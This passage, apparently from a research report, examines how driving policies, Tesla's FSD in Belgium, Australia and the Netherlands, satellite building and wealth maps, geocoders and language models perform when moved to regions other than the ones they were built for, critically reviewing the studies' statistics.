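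The two studies use somewhat different measures. Wu and colleagues report realism and safety in this test, but not how often a car reached its destination, and realism scores can differ little even when success rates differ a lot. In the NOMAD study, the unadapted Boston policy scored only 0.02 lower on realism than the one that imitated local drivers, although its success rate was 13 points lower. Each TerraZero figure also averages only about 100 scenes, and in the safety test the other cars replay their recorded movements and cannot react. Still, a difference of 0.001 is very small, and a policy that always kept to the right-hand lane would probably have done much worse on both measures.

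Part of the explanation may be that in Boston, keeping right and following the lane's direction produce the same movements. A policy that imitates Boston drivers can learn either rule and look equally good, and only a test in a city with left-hand traffic shows which one it learned. TerraZero's US policy had the same ambiguity in its maps, but its rewards include penalties for poor alignment with the lane and for driving against its direction. Because the map specifies every lane's direction, that direction predicted reward more reliably than the side of the road did. Wu and colleagues themselves credit two other features of the training. They varied how the vehicles handled and how much each reward counted from one episode to the next, and the policy could observe both settings, so it had to adapt to its situation.

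Self-play alone cannot explain TerraZero's result, because the NOMAD policy trained on Boston's map also used self-play and still fell well short in Singapore. A larger number of maps is also unlikely to explain it, since a TerraZero policy trained on just five invented towns averaged 0.720 for realism across all test locations, compared with 0.731 for the best policy. The remaining possible explanations are the lane penalties, the random variation and the absence of human habits to preserve. The two studies differ in all three, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. A useful next experiment would add the lane penalties to the Boston policy's training and test it in Singapore again.

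### Models that work from camera images

Policies in both studies receive an accurate description of the lanes and surrounding vehicles. A camera-based model must recognise these itself, along with signs and road markings that differ between countries. For *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions to train and test vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. In one experiment, they trained a model on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on samples from Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea combined, and a group of other countries.

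The Chinese-trained model's descriptions of a scene transferred well, scoring between 92.0 and 92.7 out of 100 in every region, compared with 93.7 for the same model trained on samples from around the world. However, it chose the right driving command in only about 12% of cases, against 29.5% for the model trained worldwide. Wang, Chu and colleagues conclude that planning suffers most when a model moves to a new region. Their figures support this only for the commands, since the overall planning score, which also covers the predicted path, was higher for the Chinese-trained model (between 57 and 63) than for the model trained worldwide (51). They also give no score for the Chinese-trained model on Chinese roads, so part of its difficulty with commands may be unrelated to the change of country. Driving side does not seem to be the main problem either, because Japan drives on the left and the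 accuracy for Japan and Korea was no lower than for the United States.

The good results on description are less impressive than they look. Each reference description follows a fixed pattern covering the weather, time of day, road type, number of lanes, whether there is a junction, and the risk level. Rain and darkness look much the same everywhere, and the pattern has no place for a local sign or an unfamiliar right of way. Another vision-language model wrote the reference descriptions, so any regional assumption the two models share would count as correct.

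Flipping recordings of right-hand traffic horizontally is an easy way to turn them into something like left-hand traffic. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, tried this with PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They trained one version on unflipped US recordings and another on flipped ones, and tested both on highways in Queensland, Australia. They then fine-tuned both versions on Australian images. The table shows the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and actual steering angles.

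| Training | Error on Australian highways |
|---|---|
| US images | 344 |
| Flipped US images | 930 |
| US images, then Australian images | 4.17 |
| Flipped US images, then Australian images | 3.51 |

Training on flipped images alone made the network much worse, but it prepared the network better for fine-tuning on Australian images. A second type of network showed the same pattern. Mehraban and colleagues suggest that flipping gave the network early experience of left-hand lanes but also taught it reversed signs and lettering, which the Australian images then corrected. The poor result before fine-tuning may have another explanation. The researchers describe flipping the images but do not say whether they also reversed the steering angles. If they did not, the network would have learned to steer right on bends to the left. Consistent with this, both networks trained on flipped images tended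 to predict angles opposite to the true ones, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.55.

Local data reduced error far more than mirroring did. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 Australian images cut the error of the network trained on unflipped images by nearly 99%, and starting from flipped images reduced the remaining error by a further 16%. The test covered only highways, which have regular lanes and few of the junctions and turns where driving side matters most.

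Mehraban and colleagues also measured which parts of the image influenced the network's predictions. In the version trained only on flipped images, 75% of the influence came from the left side of the road, more than in any other version, but this version steered worst. Relying mostly on the side of the road that matters locally is evidently not enough for a network to drive well.

### Traffic law and driving customs

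Simulation works well for questions about geometry because researchers can change one feature and hold everything else fixed. Mirroring Singapore's map, for example, removed the driving side from the comparison but kept the narrow lanes. Recordings are similarly good for measuring physical differences such as car size. These experiments all measure performance gaps, and they cannot reveal a target mismatch because they score both countries by the same rule.

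Differences in traffic law can create such a mismatch. NOMAD's rewards cover arrivals, collisions and leaving the road, but not red lights or speeding, so a car is not penalized for running a red light at an empty junction. The available maps did not include posted speed limits, so Wang, Rahmani and colleagues estimated them from the highest starting speed of any recorded vehicle in each map section. Where local drivers habitually speed, the simulator would treat their speed as the limit. The researchers note that posted limits could easily replace this estimate.

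TerraZero penalises running red lights and stop signs, but Wu and colleagues describe a single set of rules for all its maps. Places differ on whether a driver may turn at a red light after stopping. A policy trained under one rule would need separate instructions for a place with a different rule, however much it practised on the local map.

Customs are harder to write down. The realism score captures some of them indirectly, since it compares a car's speed, spacing and manoeuvres with those of local drivers. It does not directly assess signalling, use of the horn or the gestures drivers use to let each other through. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a map contains little information about these conventions. In self-play, the other cars follow the same policy, so a car mostly learns to deal with drivers who behave as it does. TerraZero adds scripted vehicles with cautious or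 assertive styles, but its designers chose those styles without basing them on the habits of any particular city.

A high realism score is also not always desirable. If drivers in a city rarely stop for people at crossings, a policy that matches them will score well for not stopping. Developers then have to decide whether the car should follow local practice, the written law or a stricter standard of their own, which they can't do from recordings of local traffic alone. Recordings also don't show how local drivers would respond to a car with foreign habits, such as one that waits too long at a roundabout, so developers have to put the car on public roads to find out.

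## Road tests of a US-built driver assistance system in Europe and Australia

Tesla, an American carmaker, sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns, but the driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes the core of the system as a neural network that imitates safe human driving. In 2026, FSD became available in a growing number of European countries, where Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. Its arrival allowed outsiders to test an American system on roads with different rules.

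### Low-speed streets in Brussels

A Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists tested Tesla's FSD on the kinds of street where those road users are most exposed. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarises the results, and Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) adds details from the full report. The group drove a Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July. The car broke the speed limit on 16 of the 29 segments of 30 km/h road they tested in Brussels, and in 5 of 12 home zones, which are residential streets with a 20 km/h limit.

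johanna.be reports that the car averaged 44 km/h on the segments where it sped. According to Carscoops, this is the mean of the highest speeds the car reached on each of those segments, so a street driven mostly at 32 km/h with a brief peak of 44 would count as 44. Citing the World Health Organization, johanna.be adds that a car travelling at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hits as one travelling at 30. If 44 is a mean of peaks, that comparison applies to the car's top speed on a typical segment where it sped and overstates the risk along the rest of the segment.

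Sixteen of 29 is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 72%. For the home zones, the interval is about 19% to 68%. These intervals account only for chance and assume that the testers drew the streets at random from all streets of that kind. The testers instead chose the streets, so the true rate across Brussels could lie outside the interval. The segments also may not be independent, since a single wrong map entry would count several times if several segments shared it. The car went faster where traffic flowed freely, so on some streets the vehicles ahead may have kept it within the limit.

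The car also displayed too high a limit on roughly 90% of the 30 km/h segments, or about 26 of 29. In some cases the screen briefly showed the 30 km/h sign and then returned to 50. The testers had set the permitted excess over the limit to zero and switched off a setting that adjusts the maximum speed to the context, so a wrong limit is the most likely cause of the speeding. Something else must also have influenced the car's speed, because it stayed within 30 km/h on about ten of the segments where it displayed a higher limit.

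Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, which are roads that cars and bicycles share. FSD repeatedly tried to do so, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, quotes the report's finding that the car did not display the correct 30 km/h limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. The headline omits the group's observation, reported by johanna.be, that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

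### A hundred days in Queensland

In a longer test in Australia, Zuduo Zheng, a transport engineer at the University of Queensland, and colleagues used FSD in a Tesla Model Y every day for more than 100 days (Zheng, 2026, *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*). They recorded over 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation. They never completed a trip without intervening.

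Many of the problems involved everyday situations:

- In school zones and other places where the speed limit changes with the time of day, the driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time. The car once obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after classes had ended.
- At a zipper merge, where two lanes become one and cars take turns, neither the Tesla nor the other car slowed down.
- The system often struggled at complex roundabouts and mistook people on e-scooters for pedestrians.
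- On one small bridge, the car weaved from side to side almost every time.

Zheng also found that the car often drove with a precision a human driver would struggle to match. The count of 500 comes to about five events a day, but without a distance or number of trips, it cannot be converted to a rate for comparison with results from elsewhere. The Brussels car ran version 14.2.2.6 of the software, while most of the Queensland driving probably used a version older than 14. The Driven's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14 review* dates the arrival of version 14 in Australia to 19 June, less than three weeks before Zheng's article appeared.

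As part of the remedy, Zheng proposes that road authorities paint clearer lane markings and repeat speed signs, which would give the system more chances to correct a misreading. This reverses the usual process of localisation, since the target country adapts to the product and pays for the changes. Human drivers would also benefit from clearer markings, so the expense may still be worthwhile.

### Which failures are regional

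A failure is regional if the system does better in its home country. Neither test included driving in the United States, so the results can't show which failures are regional. The table lists possible explanations for each problem.

| Failure | Possible regional cause | Possible general cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit in 30 km/h zones | One sign at the edge of a zone can cover every street inside it | The system may lose track of signs anywhere |
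| Overtaking on cycle streets | The law forbids a manoeuvre that is normal on most roads | The system may have missed the sign |
| School zones | Australian signs and hours | The United States also has school zones with limited hours |
| Zipper merges | Local rules on who goes first | Reading another driver's intentions is hard everywhere |
| Complex roundabouts | Australia has a great many | Heavy traffic and several lanes are difficult in any country |

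The wrong speed limits in Brussels could come from a regional assumption or a general fault. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that the general limit there is 30 km/h, with exceptions of 50 or 70 on certain major roads. A system that returns to 50 km/h when it has not seen a recent sign would be wrong on most Brussels streets, though right in many other towns. That would be a regional assumption, but nothing in the test shows that FSD works this way. Cannon's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* hints at a general fault, because it presents an evaluation of FSD over more than 1,000 miles for an American trucking publication and lists speed and navigation among the obstacles.

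Testing the same car with the same settings on low-speed streets in an American city, and counting the same errors, would settle the question. This would need Tesla's help because, according to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, cars in Europe and the United States run different versions of the software that are not directly comparable. Using an ordinary American Tesla would therefore change the software as well as the country.

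The evidence for a regional cause is stronger on cycle streets. FSD drove considerately around cyclists but still tried to pass them, which suggests that it had detected them and was applying a rule that is acceptable on other roads. This is a target mismatch, because overtaking cyclists is illegal there however smoothly the car does it. Training on more local recordings might not fix the problem, since the network would also copy any illegal overtaking by Belgian drivers. Developers would have to give it the rule directly or select recordings of drivers who obey it.

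Some speeding is also intentional. Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the limit it has detected, in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic. To support the request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the car had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median of the traffic around it. That is a good result by the standard of local practice, but a speed limit applies even when everyone breaks it. The sample could also miss the problem found in Brussels. If the detected limit is the one shown on the screen, a car doing 44 in a 30 zone that it displays as a 50 zone would not be in the sample, because it has not exceeded the detected limit.

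### The Dutch tests and Tesla's safety data

The most extensive testing in Europe took place in the Netherlands. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an investigation of more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because the car strictly monitors the driver.

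That conclusion is compatible with the results from Brussels, because RDW assessed a car with an attentive person in it. When a driver brakes in a 30 km/h zone or stops an illegal overtaking manoeuvre, the system's error doesn't appear in the collision figures. A regional assumption can therefore be common and still cause few crashes, as long as drivers know the local rules and pay attention. Displaying the wrong speed limit makes it harder for them to do so. The Brussels report, quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), compares the display to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver" that the limit is 50 km/h.

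Tesla has published collision counts for the system's first two months of use in the Netherlands. Tesla North (2026), an enthusiast site, reproduces the counts by type of road.

| Roads | FSD, million km | FSD collisions | Manual, million km | Manual collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 16.6 | 0 | 158.7 | 33 |
| Other roads | 7.0 | 3 | 152.9 | 109 |

From these counts, Tesla claims 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD. However, 70% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 51% of the manual distance, and highways have fewer collisions per kilometre. At the manual rate for each type of road, the FSD distance would have produced about 8.5 collisions, 3.5 on highways and 5.0 elsewhere. FSD had three, which is 2.8 times fewer. All three happened off the highways, on the type of road that includes the streets tested in Brussels. With five collisions expected there, chance alone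 would produce three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

Thai (2026) reports a later update showing a 5.2-fold reduction, based on data covering 65 million kilometres in five EU countries. More distance reduces the role of chance, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. If they take over in heavy traffic or on confusing streets, more of the difficult driving is done manually. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that their results are not causal estimates.

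RDW said that between approval and about mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars drove some 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla counted three collisions over almost the same distance. Presumably RDW did not consider them relevant, perhaps because they were minor or another driver was at fault.

Tesla reports that its engineers drove about 1.3 million kilometres in eight countries elsewhere in Europe with no collision caused by FSD. At the Dutch rates for manual driving, that distance would produce fewer than one collision, so zero is unremarkable. The engineers also ran over 230,000 checks at fixed points, such as traffic lights and pedestrian crossings, in six European cities, and FSD passed more than 99% of them. It yielded correctly to cyclists in 99.9% of cases, which agrees with the courtesy observed in Brussels. It passed 98.9% of 6,974 checks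 at roundabouts, failing about 77. These high scores do not contradict the Belgian findings, because a test of yielding would not detect a wrong speed limit or an illegal overtaking.

Tesla also compares FSD driving in North America with manual driving in Europe, and treats the lower collision rates with FSD as evidence that the system is safe in different settings. But the two groups drove on different roads under different rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the country. It therefore provides almost no information about whether FSD would keep its advantage in another country.

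Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's studies for the news agency Reuters were also critical. They considered the distance driven in Europe too short to compare crash rates. Tesla had used substitutes such as honking, indicator use and hard braking. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger, and thought hard braking was better but had no well-established link to crash rates. They also objected that professional drivers had tested FSD while ordinary owners had done the manual driving. All seven said that the study contained no evidence for Tesla's claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

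Reuters also obtained emails between Tesla and the Dutch regulator, RDW. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of work, and that a week later an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the regulator might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector travelling to watch, and RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. RDW says that it assesses all manufacturers independently and that such contact is routine. The emails do not show that any particular result was wrong, but they make it more important for other countries to check the results themselves, since many have relied on the Dutch work.

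### How approval spreads through the EU

European rules require an authority to approve a vehicle system before drivers can use it, and FSD did not fit the existing regulation for driver assistance. Tesla therefore used an exemption procedure known as Article 39. Ford had already used it for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The procedure has four main steps:

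1. The authority in one member state examines the system and grants a provisional approval, which is valid only in that country. RDW did this in April 2026.
2. The same authority asks the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU.
3. While the request is pending, other member states can accept the provisional approval for their own roads.
4. The member states vote in a technical committee. If they approve the request, the system becomes legal in all 27.

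The third step allows a system to spread before the vote. newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia and Denmark followed the Netherlands, and that Belgium became the fifth country in June. Flanders, one of Belgium's three regions, made the decision, but under Belgian law it applied nationwide. A Flemish minister therefore allowed FSD on the Brussels streets where the car later sped.

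Flanders ran a local check in which one test vehicle drove 5,000 km. According to EVwire, the check focused on situations that differ from those on Dutch roads, including trams, cycle streets and temporary signs at roadworks. The Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, told Belga News Agency that Belgium had access to all the Dutch test data and did not have to start from scratch.

The 5,000 km test was too short to measure crash risk. At the Dutch rate for manual driving off the highways, only about one in 280 tests of that length would include a collision. But it was more than twelve times as long as johanna.be's test, which found frequent errors on low-speed streets, so a check aimed at cycle streets should have found the overtaking problem if the software behaved the same way then. After johanna.be published its findings, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters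 that FSD adapts over time and that the driver "remains 100% responsible", according to Claims Journal. On that view, a country can approve a system with known regional errors because the driver's local knowledge will make up for them.

Northern regulators have been more sceptical. newmobility.news reports that Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" that Tesla let FSD exceed posted limits, and that Finnish officials questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Both countries point to training data weighted towards California. Winter tests could address Finland's concern but not Sweden's, because Tesla chose to allow speeding, which is unlawful however well the system drives.

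By late November, 12 member states had endorsed the system, three short of the number required (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The states in favour must also represent 65% of the EU's population, which gives large countries extra weight. Germany's transport minister supports approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The committee has discussed the request at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December (San Vicente, 2026, *Tesla FSD*), and the draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The Commission wants further safety-related changes to the system before any EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

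### Local preparation in China, Tokyo and London

Tesla's experience in China suggests that a system can handle ordinary traffic abroad with little local data. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving takes China's toughest test yet* reports that FSD outperformed its Chinese rivals in a driving test, although data export laws had kept Tesla from using local driving data. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, credited simulation and test tracks. This fits the simulation in which a policy trained on US maps drove well in Singapore. But the Chinese test included no bad weather, and outperforming rivals does not show that FSD follows every local rule. In early December, FSD's availability in China was still limited, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026).

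Robotaxi companies face a stricter requirement because their cars have no local driver to correct them. In December 2024, the American company Waymo announced that it would begin in Tokyo by having employees of the taxi company Nihon Kotsu drive its cars manually and map the city before the software took over. The British company Wayve trains a single driving model that is meant to work without detailed maps, and in June 2025 it announced a robotaxi trial in London with Uber. Waymo announced its own plans for London that October. Driving in London would test whether Waymo's system transfers to another country, but it would not test this for Wayve, which is based there.

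## Maps checked against the places they show

The driving policy that adapted to Singapore practised on an accurate map of the city. Many places have no such map, so companies and researchers increasingly use AI to draw one from satellite images. Anyone who visits can compare the map with the place itself, so regional assumptions are easier to find in maps than in most AI systems.

Making and using an automated map involves four main steps:

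1. Satellites photograph the area. The pictures have to be clear, recent and sharp enough to show small buildings.
2. A detection model outlines the buildings. This is easiest where buildings stand apart and contrast with the ground.
3. A geocoder, which is a program that turns an address into coordinates, finds the place a user typed. Most geocoders rely on named streets and numbered houses.
4. A routing program finds the quickest path along the roads. It usually plans for a car, and it treats a road as open until someone reports otherwise.

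### How a model outlines buildings

*Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google made Open Buildings, which at first covered Africa. Each pixel in the satellite images is 50 cm across on the ground. The model estimates how likely each pixel is to be part of a building, and a program then treats every connected patch of likely pixels as one building, so two houses whose pixels touch are counted as one. To prevent this, the researchers shrank each building in the training labels by a pixel, so that the model would learn to leave gaps. They also gave more weight to pixels near the edges of buildings. Removing this weighting reduced accuracy more than removing any other technique they tested.

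In some settlements, annotators could not see where one building ended and the next began. They labeled these clusters "dense buildings", and the model was trained on them as ordinary buildings. The annotators were also told to ignore small outbuildings, such as grain stores, in family compounds. That makes sense for counting homes, but a survey of food storage would need to include the grain stores.

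Accuracy varied between landscapes. Around Timbuktu in Mali, roofs were hard to distinguish from sand. In Cairo, the model tended to split large buildings into several small ones. *GlobalBuildingMap* reports that Google's data also missed many buildings in a dense part of Cairo, although its researchers were comparing Google's data with their own product. Sirko and colleagues therefore calculated a separate confidence threshold for each part of Africa. Users can discard detections below the local threshold, which removes false buildings but may also remove real ones.

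### Precision, recall and total area

Researchers score building detection with two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all detections}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all real buildings}}$$

A detection usually counts as correct if its overlap with a real building, measured as for the cars above, is at least 0.5.

In a hypothetical informal settlement of 100 homes, each covering 30 m², a model outlines 20 homes correctly and merges the other 80 into five shapes, each covering 16 homes and the gaps between them. Each merged shape covers 528 m², so its overlap with any one home is only 30/528, or about 0.06, and all five count as false detections. Precision is 20/25, or 0.80, and recall is 20/100, or 0.20. The total mapped area is 3,240 m², close to the actual 3,000 m². If five people live in each home, a planner who counts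 shapes would estimate 125 residents, and one who divides the total area by 30 m² to count homes would estimate 540, compared with the true 500.

In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between total area and individual buildings in real data. They compared seven products with reference maps of 135 places, many of them in poorer countries. The table shows median results for the three products that outline individual buildings.

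| Product | Precision | Recall | Error in total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | 0.720 | 0.926 | +9.3% |
| Global Building Atlas | 0.533 | 0.721 | +12.4% |
| 3D-GloBFP | 0.462 | 0.449 | −4.5% |

3D-GloBFP detected fewer than half of the buildings in a typical place but came closest on total area. Overture's lead is probably exaggerated because it shares source data with some of the reference maps. Overture and the Global Building Atlas showed about 16% too many buildings, so merging was not the typical error, and the false detections tended to be small. The scoring excluded anything under 20 m², including the smallest shacks.

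### Differences between regions

Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, tested four products against 1.49 million buildings that analysts had outlined by hand. All four were significantly less accurate in Africa and Asia, and most were also less accurate in dense cities. Some of the apparent errors may be real buildings that were built after the reference images were taken. The median reference image dates from 2017, while one product dates from 2023 and another from 2026, and many African and Asian cities are growing fast. Balogun and colleagues found that comparing one product with reference images of the same date raised its score by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

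The grid-based products that Balogun and colleagues tested did better where buildings were dense. This seems to contradict the result for dense cities, but Balogun and colleagues scored whether each grid cell contained any buildings, while Lahrichi and colleagues scored how much building area it contained. If 95% of a district's cells contain buildings, a product that marks every cell as built-up gets a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, however badly it estimates the area. The product with the best score for 100-metre cells overestimated building area by 184.5%.

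OpenStreetMap, a free map drawn largely by volunteers, covers urban buildings far more completely in some regions than in others. Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*, estimated the true building area of 13,189 urban centres and calculated how much of it the map included. At the start of 2023, average completeness was 71% in Europe and Central Asia, 64% in North America, 30% in sub-Saharan Africa, 20% in Latin America and 9% in South Asia.

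Wealth explains only part of this pattern, because coverage also depends on where aid groups work and what governments allow. Urban centres in the areas with the lowest human development averaged 28% coverage, compared with 17% in areas that the United Nations classes as having high (but not very high) development. Humanitarian projects had organised over half of the building edits in sub-Saharan Africa, whereas Chinese law prevents volunteers from mapping.

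Automated datasets now contain far more buildings than OpenStreetMap. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) reports 2.75 billion in its own dataset, compared with 0.45 billion in OpenStreetMap. But automated datasets can still omit whole neighbourhoods. *Narrowing the gap for city building height predictions* reports that Mukuru, an informal settlement in Nairobi, was missing from Microsoft's data, present in Google's and partly mapped in OpenStreetMap. For Quito, Google's data had over 1.1 million buildings and OpenStreetMap's had 64,309. The average building in OpenStreetMap was about two and a half times as large as in Google's data, perhaps because volunteers map big buildings first or draw a whole block as one shape.

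Such gaps make OpenStreetMap an unreliable standard for judging other maps. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) found that Google's and Microsoft's building datasets matched it well in Houston and Berlin, but that Accra and Caracas might be under-represented. Where OpenStreetMap is incomplete, a mismatch could be an error in either map. A dataset's accuracy in one country is also a poor predictor of its accuracy in another. *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases* checked four datasets in Tanzania and the Philippines and found that the biases differed by dataset and by country.

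### Wealth maps in town and country

Some maps estimate how wealthy each area is. Researchers train a model to predict household survey results from satellite images, then apply it to places without a survey. Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used such maps to direct aid.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, trained a separate model for each of ten countries, so none of the errors they found came from using a model outside the country it was trained on. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth rankings was 0.71–0.83 for whole countries, but fell to 0.51–0.74 among urban areas and 0.40–0.82 among rural ones. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban from rural areas. Urban areas are usually richer, so a model that could do only this would rank areas fairly well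 nationally but could not distinguish a rich district from a slum.

The researchers then simulated programmes that gave aid to the areas a map ranked poorest. In countries where poverty is mainly rural, the maps tended to overestimate the wealth of rural areas relative to towns, so rural areas received too little aid. In countries with a lot of urban poverty, the maps overestimated the wealth of towns, so aid could miss the urban poor. Adjusting the averages separately for urban and rural areas helped in some countries, but it required reliable records of which areas were urban.

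Wealth maps also tend to make poor places look richer and rich places look poorer. Suppose two villages look identical from above, but one scores 20 on a wealth index and the other 60. A model that minimises its average squared error will predict 40 for both. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes a correction that almost eliminates this bias in averages for regions with at least 100 surveyed neighbourhoods or villages. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) instead gives each neighbourhood a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, so an aid agency could see that the two villages might differ.

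Both studies measure wealth with an index based on possessions such as a television, a car and a flush toilet, and neither method changes that definition. A family that keeps its wealth in cattle could score low on the index, and even a perfect prediction of it would then rank that family as poor. This would be a target mismatch for an aid programme in a herding region.

### Finding an address without a street name

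In many places, people give directions by landmark, such as "behind the mosque, second gate". A geocoder designed for street names and numbers may locate only the neighbourhood, or the wrong mosque.

Language models can interpret some descriptions of this kind. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) trained models to convert biologists' notes on where they had collected specimens into coordinates. The models did worse in the United States than elsewhere, apparently because the training records were spread thinly over a large country. The density of local data seems to have mattered more than whether the country was Western. The study measures how many predictions fall within 10 km and 1 km of the true location, which may be accurate enough for recording a plant specimen but not for delivering a parcel.

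Location codes work without street names. Google's Plus Codes divide the Earth into a grid of squares 20 degrees wide, then repeatedly divide each square into 20 rows and 20 columns. Each pair of characters identifies one square at the next level. Ten characters narrow the location to 1/8000 of a degree, or about 14 metres at the equator. The code gives a house in an unnamed alley an address, but flats on different floors share the same code, and a courier can't tell from it which alley to take.

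Landmark directions are closer to how people talk. In India, Google Maps can describe a shared location by the landmarks around it. This requires an up-to-date record of shops, temples and petrol stations. Google says it has mapped 35 million businesses and places in the country.

Google introduced motorcycle routing in India in 2017 and later extended it to other countries in Asia and Africa. Motorcycles can use lanes too narrow for cars and get through traffic faster. A route planned for a car may therefore be needlessly long for a motorcyclist and give the wrong arrival time, however much data on car journeys the system has.

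### The bridge over the Ramganga

On 24 November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding died when their car fell from a damaged bridge over the Ramganga river in Uttar Pradesh, India. Police believed Google Maps had led them there, according to the BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*. Local people knew about the damage and avoided the bridge, but the men were not from the area, and no barriers or signs warned them.

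Early reports described the bridge as unfinished. Jagran's *3 मौतों के बाद भी 5 बार अटकी फाइल* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, says the bridge opened in April 2023 and floods washed away its approach road later that year. A police officer quoted by Deccan Herald dated the flood to 2024 and said the change "had not been updated in the system". On either account, the bridge was dangerous months before the crash. If Jagran is right that it had been open to traffic, the map was once correct but had become out of date.

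The police opened a case against four engineers from the state's public works department. The Week's *PWD Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case* (2024) reports that they also investigated a regional Google officer, whom the complaint did not name at that stage. Google said it was cooperating. Jagran reports that the authorities took action against engineers, but that the repair still had no funding in October 2026.

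Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee, told the BBC that the company learns of closures from governments, users and phone movements, and that staff then check satellite images and official notices. Nair said that Singapore has a system for authorities to report road changes to mapping apps, but India does not. Phone data may not make up for missing reports on a rural road, because a bridge that everyone avoids can look much like one that few people use.

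The missing barriers are the best-supported cause, since a barrier could have stopped any driver, with or without an app. But the app also matters, because it guides people who lack the local knowledge that kept residents safe. Flemish officials relied on similar knowledge when they held drivers responsible for Tesla's errors.

The BBC lists earlier deaths in Maharashtra and Kerala after drivers reportedly followed the app into water. In July 2026, five people were injured near Etawah, also in Uttar Pradesh, when their car went into a canal, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal* (2026). These cases show how an outdated or mistaken route can kill, but they don't establish how often this happens. Google Maps handles around 50 million searches a day in India, and nobody has counted the routes that were wrong but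 harmless.

### Asking a language model for directions

*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) asked language models to reconstruct journeys and found that they did worse in the Global South, with a gap of up to 50% between Africa and North America for some models. The divide looks neater than it is because the study unusually counts Southeast Asia, where the models did well, as part of the Global North, and Oceania as part of the South. The models also did better on journeys by car, bus and bicycle, which follow well-defined routes.

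In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, models did worst on Africa and Asia, and South America was among their best regions. North America accounts for 78% of the questions, so the overall score barely reflects the weak results for Africa and Asia. Gaps also exist within rich countries. *CARTE* (2026) tested 35 models on the regions of mainland France and found a gap of twelve percentage points between the regions the models knew best and least.

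Letting a model search the web may not be enough to correct this. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with web search used less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines did.

### Borders that depend on the viewer

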